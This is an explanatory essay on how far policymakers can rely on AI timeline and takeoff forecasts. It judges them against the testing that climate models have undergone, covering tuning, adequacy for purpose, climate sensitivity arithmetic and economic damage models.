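# How far policy can rely on AI timeline and takeoff models, judged by the tests climate models have passed

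## What climate models and AI forecasting models are

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how heat, air and water move around the planet, and how that movement changes when something alters the planet's energy balance. An AI forecasting model estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or how fast it will improve afterwards. Governments have used climate models for decades, for instance to set emission targets and plan flood defences. AI forecasting models are much newer and small teams build most of them, but their results now reach governments too.

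The comparison between climate models and AI forecasting models comes partly from RAND, a US institute that does research for policymakers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for influential AI forecasting models to face adversarial scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling, intelligence forecasting or macroeconomic projection. What would such scrutiny require, and how much of it have AI forecasting models had?

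### General circulation models

The most detailed climate models are general circulation models, or GCMs. A GCM divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes, typically around 100 kilometres across and stacked in dozens of layers. At each time step, a fraction of an hour, it calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and humidity change in each box of air, and how currents, heat and salt change in each box of ocean. The equations express the conservation of energy, mass and momentum, which physicists understood long before computers existed. Simplified formulas called parameterisations represent clouds and other processes too small for the grid.

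The modeller supplies the outside influences: greenhouse gas concentrations, the strength of sunlight, dust and haze from volcanoes, industrial pollution, and changes in land use. The model then simulates the weather in every box for a century or more, and modellers average it over twenty or thirty years to get a climate. They call the result a projection because it depends on assumed future emissions. If the world emits less than the modeller assumed, the projected temperature can differ from the observed one even if the physics was right.

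Climate projections can run to 2100, even though daily weather forecasts lose their value after about two weeks, because they estimate long-term averages rather than the weather on particular days. A weather forecast starts from today's measured atmosphere, and small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1963 that this happens even with very simple equations. In January, we can predict that July will be warmer in Oslo because the city gets far more sunlight then, but we can't predict whether 14 July will be hot. When modellers run one GCM many times from slightly different starting points, the daily weather in the runs soon diverges, but the thirty-year global averages stay close together.

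What holds those averages in place is the energy balance. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes to space, and scientists express the change as a forcing, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide gives a forcing of roughly 4. The Earth then warms until it sends out enough additional heat to close the gap, so in the simplest form:

*eventual warming = forcing ÷ extra heat lost to space per degree of warming*

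If each degree of warming sends another 1.3 watts per square metre out to space, then doubling carbon dioxide, which traps about 4 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3 °C. This eventual warming is called the climate sensitivity. Most of the uncertainty is in the 1.3 figure, because clouds may trap more or less heat as the world warms. The reasoning works best for global averages over decades, because natural swings in the ocean can easily hide the trend in a single region over the next ten years.

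Climate modelling goes back to 1896, when Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide by hand. Norman Phillips simulated the circulation of the atmosphere on a computer in the mid-1950s. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a single column of air to represent the whole atmosphere and calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by a little over 2 °C. Manabe and Kirk Bryan joined a model ocean to a model atmosphere in 1969. Modelling centres in many countries now run the same standard experiments and publish the results side by side. Scientists can check the oldest of these calculations against half a century of measurements.

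### Timeline models, takeoff models and scenarios

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Early ones compared computers with brains. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast 2029, and he has kept that date. Ajeya Cotra refined the approach in her 2020 Biological Anchors report for the funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system to human ability, using the human brain, a human lifetime and the whole of natural selection as reference points. She counted better algorithms as extra computation, and forecasters call the total effective compute. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about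 2040 two years later.

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a measure that forecasters could extrapolate from instead of the brain. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made that trend the centre of its model in December 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead were using a doubling time of four to four and a half months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

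A takeoff model estimates how fast AI improves once it does much of AI research itself. For years people debated this in words, with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that takeoff would be fast and Paul Christiano that it would be slow. Tom Davidson quantified it in 2023 with a model in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, which speeds up research and produces AI that can take over still more. His own settings gave human-level AI in 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 forecasts both the timeline and the takeoff. One of its builders, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote at the time that he trusted the takeoff forecast less.

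A scenario forecast tells a detailed story of one possible future. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025 with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain until its systems surpass people at every task during 2027. Kokotajlo describes his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote alone in 2021, as almost entirely intuition. *AI 2027* drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and comments from experts. Its writers consider the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extended straight-line trends to that point and then had to guess how much AI would speed up its own development. They thought 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than they described.

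The dates in these forecasts have moved a good deal. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mainly because the team had overrated how much AI would speed up research before that point. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had brought his median for the same milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought AI would probably become able to replace human AI researchers during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra has moved in the same direction. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she observes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds, though this should not be read as her forecast.

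### A date needs a milestone

Many of these forecasts circulate as dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. Sarma and colleagues set out eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Another definition scores AI on ten mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57% on that scale. Other forecasters, including Cotra, predict when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, but summaries of her work regularly report her 2050 date as a forecast of AGI.

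The choice of milestone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Some of that gap makes sense, since employers may take a long time to adopt a machine that can do a job. Some of it looks like an effect of the wording, since a machine that outperforms people at every task ought to be able to do every job.

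A capability can also exist in a laboratory for years before it changes an economy. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists events that other people mean when they talk about timelines, including human extinction and the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

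The AI Futures Project has largely given up the word AGI and forecasts a ladder of narrower milestones. Its definitions, slightly simplified, are these:

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
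| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | The AI's lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | The AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

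The model behind *AI 2027* forecast a "superhuman coder", equal to a whole staff of top programmers with thirty copies of each, all working thirty times faster. An Automated Coder has to meet a weaker standard, so dates for the two cannot be compared directly. Tying a milestone to a measurement is even harder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

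It also matters whether a forecast date is the most likely one or the median. *AI 2027* shows roughly the course of events its writers thought most likely, and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that their median date was somewhat later. However it is worded, a timeline forecast concerns a single event that may never happen, whereas a climate projection describes an average over decades, in which year-to-year variations largely cancel out.

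### Words for testing a model

Suppose a household wants to predict how much gas it will burn in a winter. It sets up a spreadsheet with one formula:

*gas = a + b × cold*

Here *a* is the gas used for cooking and hot water, and *b* is the gas the house needs for each degree-day of cold. A degree-day is one day on which the outdoor temperature is one degree below some comfortable level. The house used 11,000 kilowatt-hours in a past winter with 2,000 degree-days and 13,000 in another with 2,400. Only *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 5 fit both winters.

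Verification means checking that the spreadsheet does the intended calculations, without mistyped cells or mixed-up units. Validation means checking that the formula describes the house well enough for the purpose. A spreadsheet can calculate correctly with a formula that leaves out the heat lost through an open bathroom window. Choosing *a* and *b* to match the two bills is tuning, and the match is then no evidence that the formula is right, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit the bills from any two winters that weren't equally cold.

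A hindcast runs the spreadsheet over past winters and compares the results with the old bills. It is an out-of-sample test only if nobody used those bills to build or tune the formula. If a third winter had 2,200 degree-days, the spreadsheet gives 12,000 kilowatt-hours. A bill close to that is evidence for the formula, while a bill for 16,000 means the formula has missed something. A household that looked at the third bill before settling on the formula has weakened the test. Next winter's bill is a cleaner test because the formula can't have been tuned to it.

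A model's past accuracy is little evidence of its future accuracy if the system it describes changes. Climate modellers face a version of this problem because carbon dioxide is rising beyond anything in the instrumental record, although the conservation laws stay the same. The problem is much worse for takeoff models, because they describe a period in which AI does the research, and no past data come from such a period.

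The AI Futures Project found failures of both verification and validation in the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The verification failure was a bug in the code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to full coding automation. The validation failure was an assumption, which the team hadn't noticed, that software progress never gets harder. The team fixed both and published the effect on its forecast dates, though it says that only some of the numbers in the new model rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

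Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) tested their scenario out of sample in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by comparing it with what had happened since, but they were grading their own work. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check on the quantity that matters most to takeoff models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's, from which much of the later work descends.

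## Decide what the model is needed for

Replicating Cotra's model could show whether the code does what she intended and how much the forecast date changes when the inputs change, but not whether the model is true. According to a well-known argument, nobody can prove that any model of nature or society is true. A policymaker can instead state what the model is needed for and ask whether it is good enough for that purpose.

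### Why nobody can prove such a model true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz wrote *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) when researchers were claiming to have verified and validated their models of Yucca Mountain, the proposed site of a nuclear waste store in Nevada. They take "verify" to mean "show to be true", which is much stronger than checking that a program calculates correctly. They argue that such proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where we know every component to be correct. A groundwater model does not meet this condition, because it needs figures for rock that nobody has drilled and treats a block of ground many metres wide as if it were uniform.

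A close match with observations doesn't prove the model right either, because a different model might match them equally well and two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the household with the gas spreadsheet loses 4 kilowatt-hours per degree-day through its walls and 1 through an open bathroom window. The spreadsheet leaves out the window and attributes all 5 to the walls, so it matches every past bill. The household then insulates the walls, which halves the heat lost through them. For a winter with 2,400 degree-days, the spreadsheet gives 7,000 kilowatt-hours, but the bill comes to 8,200.

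Some hydrologists tune a model on one part of the past data and check it against the rest. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the model usually does badly on the check and the modellers then adjust it, so they end up tuning it on all the data. They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened later and found that none of the models had been accurate.

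They still see a use for models, because observations can support a model more or less strongly, especially when they are numerous and varied, and modellers can ask "what if" questions to learn which measurements they most need. They also suspect the same limits apply to many economic models, which AI timeline models resemble more than they resemble a GCM.

### Adequate for what, and in whose hands

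In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker sees little point in testing whether a whole model is true, because modellers already know that it contains false simplifications. She thinks such tests can also mislead, because people who believe that a good match with data has confirmed a model may trust its other results, including those that the simplifications distort. Parker would instead test whether the model is adequate for a stated purpose. She applied this idea to climate models in a 2009 paper and developed it more generally in 2020.

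Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in one instance if using it that time achieves the purpose, even by luck. It is adequate for a *type* of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose, and how likely they need to be depends on how much is at stake. Governments need models that are adequate for a type of use. In Parker's example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model of storm surge, the seawater a hurricane pushes ashore, to predict whether the sea will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. They follow a set procedure, their computers work, and the climate is like today's.

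The model has to suit the target, the user, the method and the circumstances. Very accurate equations can fail as an explanation if they are too complicated for the user to see what matters in them. A simplification may amplify the errors that usually come with one way of estimating the starting data, so the same model fails with that method and succeeds with another. Researchers who built a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100 needed it to be reasonably accurate on floods and droughts, but also fast enough to try many policies within a five-year programme and transparent enough to use in discussions with the people affected.

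### Five questions, and a climate model

Before looking at any results, a policymaker can turn Parker's account into five questions about the intended use. Here are possible answers for two people who consult the same GCM:

| Question | A ministry setting an emissions target | An engineer sizing a town's storm drains |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantity? | Global mean temperature, averaged over twenty years | The heaviest hour of rain in the town |
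| How much error is tolerable? | About half a degree | About 10% |
| Over what time span? | The next thirty years, for a stated path of emissions | The fifty-year life of the pipes |
| Who will use the result? | Climate specialists who can compare many models | Someone who needs a single figure |
| What does a mistake cost? | A poor target, which the ministry can revise | Flooded homes, or decades with the wrong pipes |

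A GCM is adequate for the ministry because the energy balance constrains the global average temperature, errors in separate regions partly cancel, and later observations have broadly matched past projections. But its adequacy depends on the precision the ministry needs. If the ministry needed the temperature in 2100 to within a tenth of a degree, the same model would be inadequate because of the uncertainty about clouds.

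For the engineer the model is doubtful at best. A cloudburst may be a few kilometres across, while a grid box is around a hundred across, so the model has to estimate the rain with a parameterisation. Its error is also hard to measure. According to *Assessing the Quality of Regional Climate Information*, the usual tests against data don't apply to long-term regional information, because the climate is changing. The engineer would do better to start from local rain gauges and a finer model.

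Climate scientists already judge models by what they are needed for. Some of the latest generation of global climate models simulated more warming than other evidence supported. The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists gave some models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

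### One AI timeline model, four uses

Cotra's Biological Anchors calculates when somebody could afford to train a system to human ability by brute force. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that the model can limit the range of reasonable dates. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of it. He wrote that real development almost certainly won't follow the route in the model, and that the model omits factors that are "almost certain to be significant". He contrasted it with climate models, which as he understood them combine a best estimate of every major factor into a particular temperature.

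Cotra's figures imply that by 2060 companies could afford almost any training run anyone had thought necessary for transformative AI, and that by 2100 they could afford as many calculations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky therefore put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75% for 2060, and from one in three to about 90% for 2100. He thought the chance by 2036 was at least 10% and had little sympathy for estimates above 50%.

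The argument for the late limit is that once somebody can afford an expensive way to build human-level AI, they will use it, unless they have already found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky objected that the expensive method might not work with any amount of computation. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that something not far from the methods of the time was a strong contender to work. The early limit is weaker, because somebody could find a cheaper method at any time and computation can grow faster than expected. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which is hard to reconcile with a probability of at most 50% by 2036. So the biological anchors model is reasonably adequate for arguing that human-level AI is unlikely to take more than a century. It is poor for arguing that human-level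 AI will take at least fifteen years, and a government that has to prepare safeguards needs that early limit more.

The model can also show which input matters most. In 2020 the most advanced AI had taken about 10²³ calculations to train, and the requirements for human-level AI lay very roughly twelve powers of ten higher. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, then:

*years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀ g*

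Cotra expected growth of about 3.6 times a year, which would meet the requirement in 22 years. The blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts the actual growth at 10.7 times a year, which would meet it in 12. Making the requirement ten times larger would add less than two years at Cotra's rate. This calculation is much cruder than hers, but it shows why the long dispute about how to measure a brain mattered less than the growth rate. Most of her error was in algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year instead of the 30% she expected.

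Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithms, and she gave readers tools for changing the inputs. But she used single values for how fast algorithms improved and computing got cheaper, where ranges would have been better. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised this at the time, and Alexander thinks a formal test with ranges could have identified both inputs as crucial. Parker's point about method applies here, since whether the model is adequate for finding the decisive input depends on whether the user varies the inputs widely enough.

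The model is least adequate for naming a year, which is what most readers used it for. Cotra warned that she was estimating when enough computation would become affordable, not directly when transformative AI would arrive. Yet she also called the result "a rough central estimate" for the arrival date, which makes it easy to quote as one. Yudkowsky pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away, which is how far off forecasts always put strong AI, according to a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt. He asked which adjustable settings had produced such a familiar figure. Karnofsky doubts that past forecasts follow the rule. Even so, an official who has to decide whether a law must be in force by 2030 or 2045 cannot use a model in which one hastily researched input moves the answer by ten years or more.

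Governments can also use a model to set triggers, meaning observable events that oblige them to reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest using the point when AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the point when more than half of AI research is automated. Biological Anchors doesn't calculate either of these, but its inputs can serve the same purpose, because analysts can measure every year how fast spending, prices and algorithms are changing. If an agency had decided in 2020 to reopen its plans should effective compute grow much faster than Cotra assumed, it could have had a warning by 2022. Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, argued then that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. The model doesn't need to be very accurate for this, since a false alarm would only lead to an early review. Triggers based on its inputs would miss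 a new method that needs far less computation, so an agency would need others too.

### Inferring adequacy for a future nobody has seen

Parker recommends testing a model's adequacy directly where possible, by checking how often it succeeds in a sample of relevant uses. This works for a forecast of tomorrow's wind power but not for projections under several emission paths, because at most one of those paths will happen. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, noted that nobody can directly test how past accuracy bears on projections, since no observed period has had changes in forcing like those to come.

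Climate modellers therefore have to infer adequacy from other evidence. In *Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections*, Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) discuss how well a model's results fit observations, how well they agree with other models (robustness), and how far established knowledge supports the model. Fit can come from errors that cancel, and models that agree may share a mistake. Physical theory makes both less likely, because a modeller cannot adjust the conservation of energy to improve a match, but it leaves the parameterisations uncertain. Baumberger and colleagues conclude that even together the three are not sufficient, though each gives a reason for confidence that further information can strengthen. Parker objects that they say little about how to weigh these reasons against each other. Climate modellers had not settled this either. In *A climate model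 projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) reported that many studies still gave every model equal weight, for lack of an agreed alternative.

The philosopher Joel Katzav objected in 2014 that the standard is too demanding. We often cannot tell whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term change to within a stated margin, so he would assess only whether its results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that showing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that evaluators can choose an easier purpose when they cannot show that a model is adequate for a harder one. I see no conflict between this reply and Katzav's practical advice, which suits Biological Anchors well. In 2020 the model was adequate for showing that transformative AI by 2036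 was a real possibility, though many people then dismissed that possibility. Karnofsky's late limit is a stronger claim, because it also implies that a long delay would be surprising.

Other critics worry about who sets the purpose. Oreskes and colleagues noted that when modellers call a model adequate for complying with a regulation, they leave open whether the regulation is adequate. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case in microbiome research to argue that the standard can fail when different people produce and use the data. AI forecasts are often produced and used by different people too. Cotra, for example, wrote for a funder, and other people later quoted her date. The harm a mistake does also depends on the user, so a modeller who doesn't know the user cannot say how much error is tolerable.

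An AI timeline model has less of each kind of support than a GCM. Forecasters can compare its inputs with data, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate the dates against. They do see a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. Agreement between similar models is much weaker evidence. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and both were wrong by the same factor.

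The biggest difference is in background theory. AI forecasters can appeal to the economics of computer chips and to scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how AI performance improves with more computation. Yudkowsky objected that nobody really knows whether a given amount of computation will give future developers a given ability. Alexander observes that the scaling laws have mostly held since 2020, which favours Karnofsky's side of the dispute. But no deeper law guarantees that they will continue. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky trusted Biological Anchors less than climate modelling, partly because it had hardly any history, while many experts had worked on climate models for decades.

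## Separate physical law from tuned parts in a climate model

Physical theory gives a GCM support that no AI timeline model has, but it doesn't cover the GCM's parameterisations, which are tuned formulas. A formula that fits today's climate may fail in a warmer one, so before relying on a projection, a policymaker should find out how much of it comes from physical equations and how much from tuned formulas.

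### The equations

A GCM keeps accounts for every grid box. Air that leaves one box has to enter another, and water that leaves the air as rain has to reach the ground or the sea. A box gains energy when it absorbs radiation or when vapour condenses in it, and loses energy when it radiates. Momentum follows Newton's second law. For the eastward wind *u*, the model solves roughly this:

*du/dt = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + fv + F*

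The term with *p* is the push from high pressure towards low, where ρ is air density and *x* is distance eastward. If the pressure falls by 1 hectopascal over 100 kilometres, this push alone adds about 3 metres per second to the wind in an hour. The term *fv* is the deflection from the Earth's rotation, where *v* is the northward wind. *F* is friction, which comes largely from eddies smaller than a grid box, so even Newton's equation contains a term that the modeller has to estimate.

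The grid also limits the time step. In a simple numerical scheme, the calculation becomes unstable if a wave can cross more than about one box per step. The fastest pressure waves travel at roughly 300 metres per second and cross a 100-kilometre box in under six minutes. More sophisticated schemes allow steps of about half an hour. Halving the width of the boxes means four times as many boxes and twice as many steps, so it takes eight times the computation. Global models typically have boxes 25 to 300 kilometres wide (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017, *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*). Shrinking them from 100 kilometres to 100 metres, small enough to represent many individual clouds, would take about a billion times the computation.

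Radiation also follows known physics. Physicists have measured in laboratories which wavelengths each gas absorbs, and they can add up the absorption wavelength by wavelength. This calculation is too slow for a GCM, so modellers use a faster approximation, which they can check against the full calculation.

### What modellers tune

Clouds show why a GCM needs parameterisations. One model might use a relationship fitted to observations to estimate how much of a grid box is cloudy from its average humidity and temperature. Another might represent all the cumulus clouds in the box as a single plume of warm, moist air. Both formulas contain numbers that nobody can measure directly at the scale of a grid box.

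One such number scales the speed at which ice crystals fall. If a modeller raises it, the crystals drop out sooner and the ice clouds thin. The planet then absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Hourdin and colleagues show that four climate model versions from three modelling centres share this formula for fall speed, and that modellers can adjust the number to bring both flows of energy close to the observed 240 watts per square metre.

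In a 2014 survey of 23 modelling centres, 22 reported adjusting parameters to tune their models. The usual target is the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere, which 70% of the centres called decisive. An error of 1 watt per square metre in that balance shifts the simulated global temperature by about 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Modellers typically run the atmosphere alone over observed sea temperatures and adjust uncertain parameters, mostly for clouds, until the energy flows balance. They then connect the ocean and check whether the temperature is still realistic. They have room to make these adjustments because clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, and satellites can't measure that figure to better than several watts.

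The builders of some older climate models used a cruder fix, adding artificial flows to cancel the models' errors. This practice has become much rarer. The climate science blog RealClimate distinguishes it from picking the best value of an uncertain parameter within reasonable bounds.

Modellers disagree about tuning to the warming of the twentieth century. In the survey, 35% rated that record very important or decisive when they developed a model, and 30% would not consider it at all. The danger is that two errors can cancel. In a simplified form of the energy balance:

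*warming so far = forcing ÷ (extra heat lost to space per degree + heat absorbed by the deep ocean per degree)*

Suppose one model has a forcing of 1.7 watts per square metre and, for each degree of warming, loses 1.2 watts to space and sends 0.8 into the ocean. It warms by 0.85 °C. Another model has the same ocean uptake but loses only 0.7 watts to space per degree, so it is more sensitive. Its industrial haze reflects more sunlight, which reduces its forcing to 1.28, and it also warms by 0.85 °C. If greenhouse gases later raise the forcing to 4 in both models, the first warms by 2.0 °C and the second by 2.7 °C.

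A model from a US government laboratory simulated too little warming over the twentieth century because haze made its clouds too reflective. After its builders had settled on the final version, they tested other settings and got more realistic warming, but only by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than observations support.

A policymaker should therefore ask which observations a model's builders tuned it to, and the answer hasn't always been easy to find. The international comparison that preceded the IPCC's 2013 report did not require modelling centres to document their tuning.

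### Calculating 3 °C

Readers can use the IPCC's Sixth Assessment to check by hand how much of the warming estimate depends on clouds. Its chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) puts the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.93 watts per square metre, so only the heat loss per degree of warming is left to work out.

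If only the temperature changed, calculating the warming from doubled carbon dioxide would need little more than the law that relates a body's temperature to its radiation. At the Earth's average surface temperature of about 15 °C, the surface radiates 5.4 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming. About 60% of that escapes through the atmosphere, or roughly 3.3 watts. A more careful calculation gives 3.22. Doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre, so the warming would be 3.93 ÷ 3.22, or 1.2 °C.

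Warming also changes the atmosphere and the surface, and those changes are called feedbacks. The table adds them one at a time, in watts per square metre per degree:

| What changes as the planet warms | Effect on heat loss | Heat loss so far | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planet radiates more | +3.22 | 3.22 | 1.2 °C |
| The air holds more water vapour, and its upper layers warm at a different rate from the surface | −1.30 | 1.92 | 2.0 °C |
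| Snow and sea ice melt, which darkens the surface | −0.35 | 1.57 | 2.5 °C |
| Clouds change | −0.42 | 1.15 | 3.4 °C |
| Vegetation and the chemistry of the air change | +0.01 | 1.16 | 3.4 °C |

The IPCC's best estimate is lower, at 3 °C, because it also uses measured warming, ancient climates and statistical relationships between models and observations. That estimate corresponds to a heat loss of 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming.

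Clouds add less warming than water vapour but more uncertainty. The very likely range for the cloud effect runs from a 0.94 reduction in heat loss to a 0.10 increase. With everything else in the table fixed, this range gives warming of 6.1 °C at one end and 2.3 °C at the other. Varying basic radiation over its range, 3.0 to 3.4, gives only 4.2 °C and 2.9 °C. In both cases the upper end is further from the middle because the uncertain number is in the denominator. Forster and colleagues attribute about 70% of the differences in sensitivity between models to clouds, especially low ones. The parameterisations therefore account for most of the disagreement between models, but only a modest share of the warming.

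A policymaker who distrusts every cloud formula can still expect about 2 °C of warming from doubled CO2, before counting the effect of melting ice. Clouds would reduce that only if they cooled the planet more as it warmed, which the IPCC considers very unlikely.

### Climates nobody has measured

At twice today's carbon dioxide, the conservation laws will still hold and gases will still absorb radiation as they do in the laboratory. Air will still be able to hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, a thermodynamic rule that accounts for most of the water-vapour feedback. But an empirical formula for clouds is based on the conditions in which people observed them, so it may not hold in a warmer climate. The household's spreadsheet failed in the same way, because it was fitted to old bills and the owners then insulated the walls.

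Clouds over the Southern Ocean, for example, contain both ice and liquid water, and liquid clouds reflect more sunlight because they have many more, smaller particles. Warming turns ice into liquid, which brightens the clouds and slows the warming. Many models in the generation before the Sixth Assessment started with too little liquid in these clouds and too much ice to convert, so they exaggerated this effect. When modellers corrected the mixture in some newer models, the effect weakened and the models' climate sensitivity rose. Modellers can balance today's energy budget with the wrong mixture, so the error may appear only when the simulated planet warms.

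The calculation in the table is also limited because it treats the heat loss per degree as constant. In most GCMs that figure falls as the planet warms, and evidence from ancient climates suggests the same, so a second doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet more than the first. Researchers can check models against the last ice age, a warm period about three million years ago and the much hotter early Eocene, about fifty million years ago. The evidence is indirect, but it covers climates far outside the instrumental record.

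### Models that price the damage

Governments need more than a temperature projection to decide how much to spend on avoiding warming, so they have used integrated assessment models, which join a simple climate model to an economic one. The best known are DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed, and two others called PAGE and FUND. They calculate how much emissions raise the temperature, how much income is lost to the warming, and how that loss compares with the cost of cutting emissions. One result is the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from one more ton of carbon dioxide. A US government working group ran all three models and arrived at a central figure of $21 in 2010, which it raised to $33 in 2013.

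Like these economic models, AI forecasting models have no conservation laws to constrain them, so the arguments about economic models are a better guide to AI forecasting than the arguments about clouds.

The link between temperature and income is the damage function. In the 2008 version of DICE it is:

*share of income left = 1 ÷ (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)*

Here *T* is the warming, and the modeller chooses π₁ and π₂. This shape doesn't follow from any economic theory. Suppose two modellers agree that 3 °C of warming would cost 3% of income, but one thinks the loss grows with the square of the warming and the other with its fourth power. At 2 °C they differ by less than one percentage point. At 6 °C the first expects a loss of 12% and the second a loss of 48%.

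The economist Robert Pindyck made this his main criticism of the models. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) calls the damage functions "completely made up" and the models close to useless for analysing policy. Modellers usually choose the numbers so that a few degrees of warming cost a few per cent of income, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus supported his choice with an IPCC estimate of a 1 to 5% loss at 4 °C, but the IPCC had taken that estimate from a survey of such models. Pindyck also doubts that warming lowers only the level of income, as the functions assume. Data from 136 countries over fifty years suggest that warming slows growth, and such losses compound. If growth fell from 2% to 1.9% a year, income after a century would be about 9% lower.

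He objects just as strongly to the choice of discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money. The standard formula is:

*R = δ + ηg*

In this formula, δ is how much less we value people's welfare merely because it comes later, *g* is the growth in consumption per person, and η is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The economist Nicholas Stern set δ near zero on ethical grounds and η at 1. Nordhaus tried to match market data, with δ at 1.5% and η at 2. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Stern's discount rate is 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. A loss of $1,000 a century from now is worth $138 today at Stern's rate and about $5 at Nordhaus's. Stern's analysis implied a social cost of carbon above $200, and Nordhaus's about $20 or less. Their other assumptions also differed, and Pindyck argues that each would have reached the other's conclusion with the other's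 inputs.

Modellers can answer part of this. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* reviews models that include uncertainty about the climate and the economy instead of using single values, and reports that this may significantly change the best policy. I think this is a good answer where evidence can narrow the range of values. Pindyck complained in 2013 that climate sensitivity was highly uncertain, with studies implying roughly a 5% chance that it exceeded 7 °C. By 2021 the IPCC's very likely range was 2 to 5 °C. The answer is much weaker for the damage from 6 °C of warming, because that range would also be a guess.

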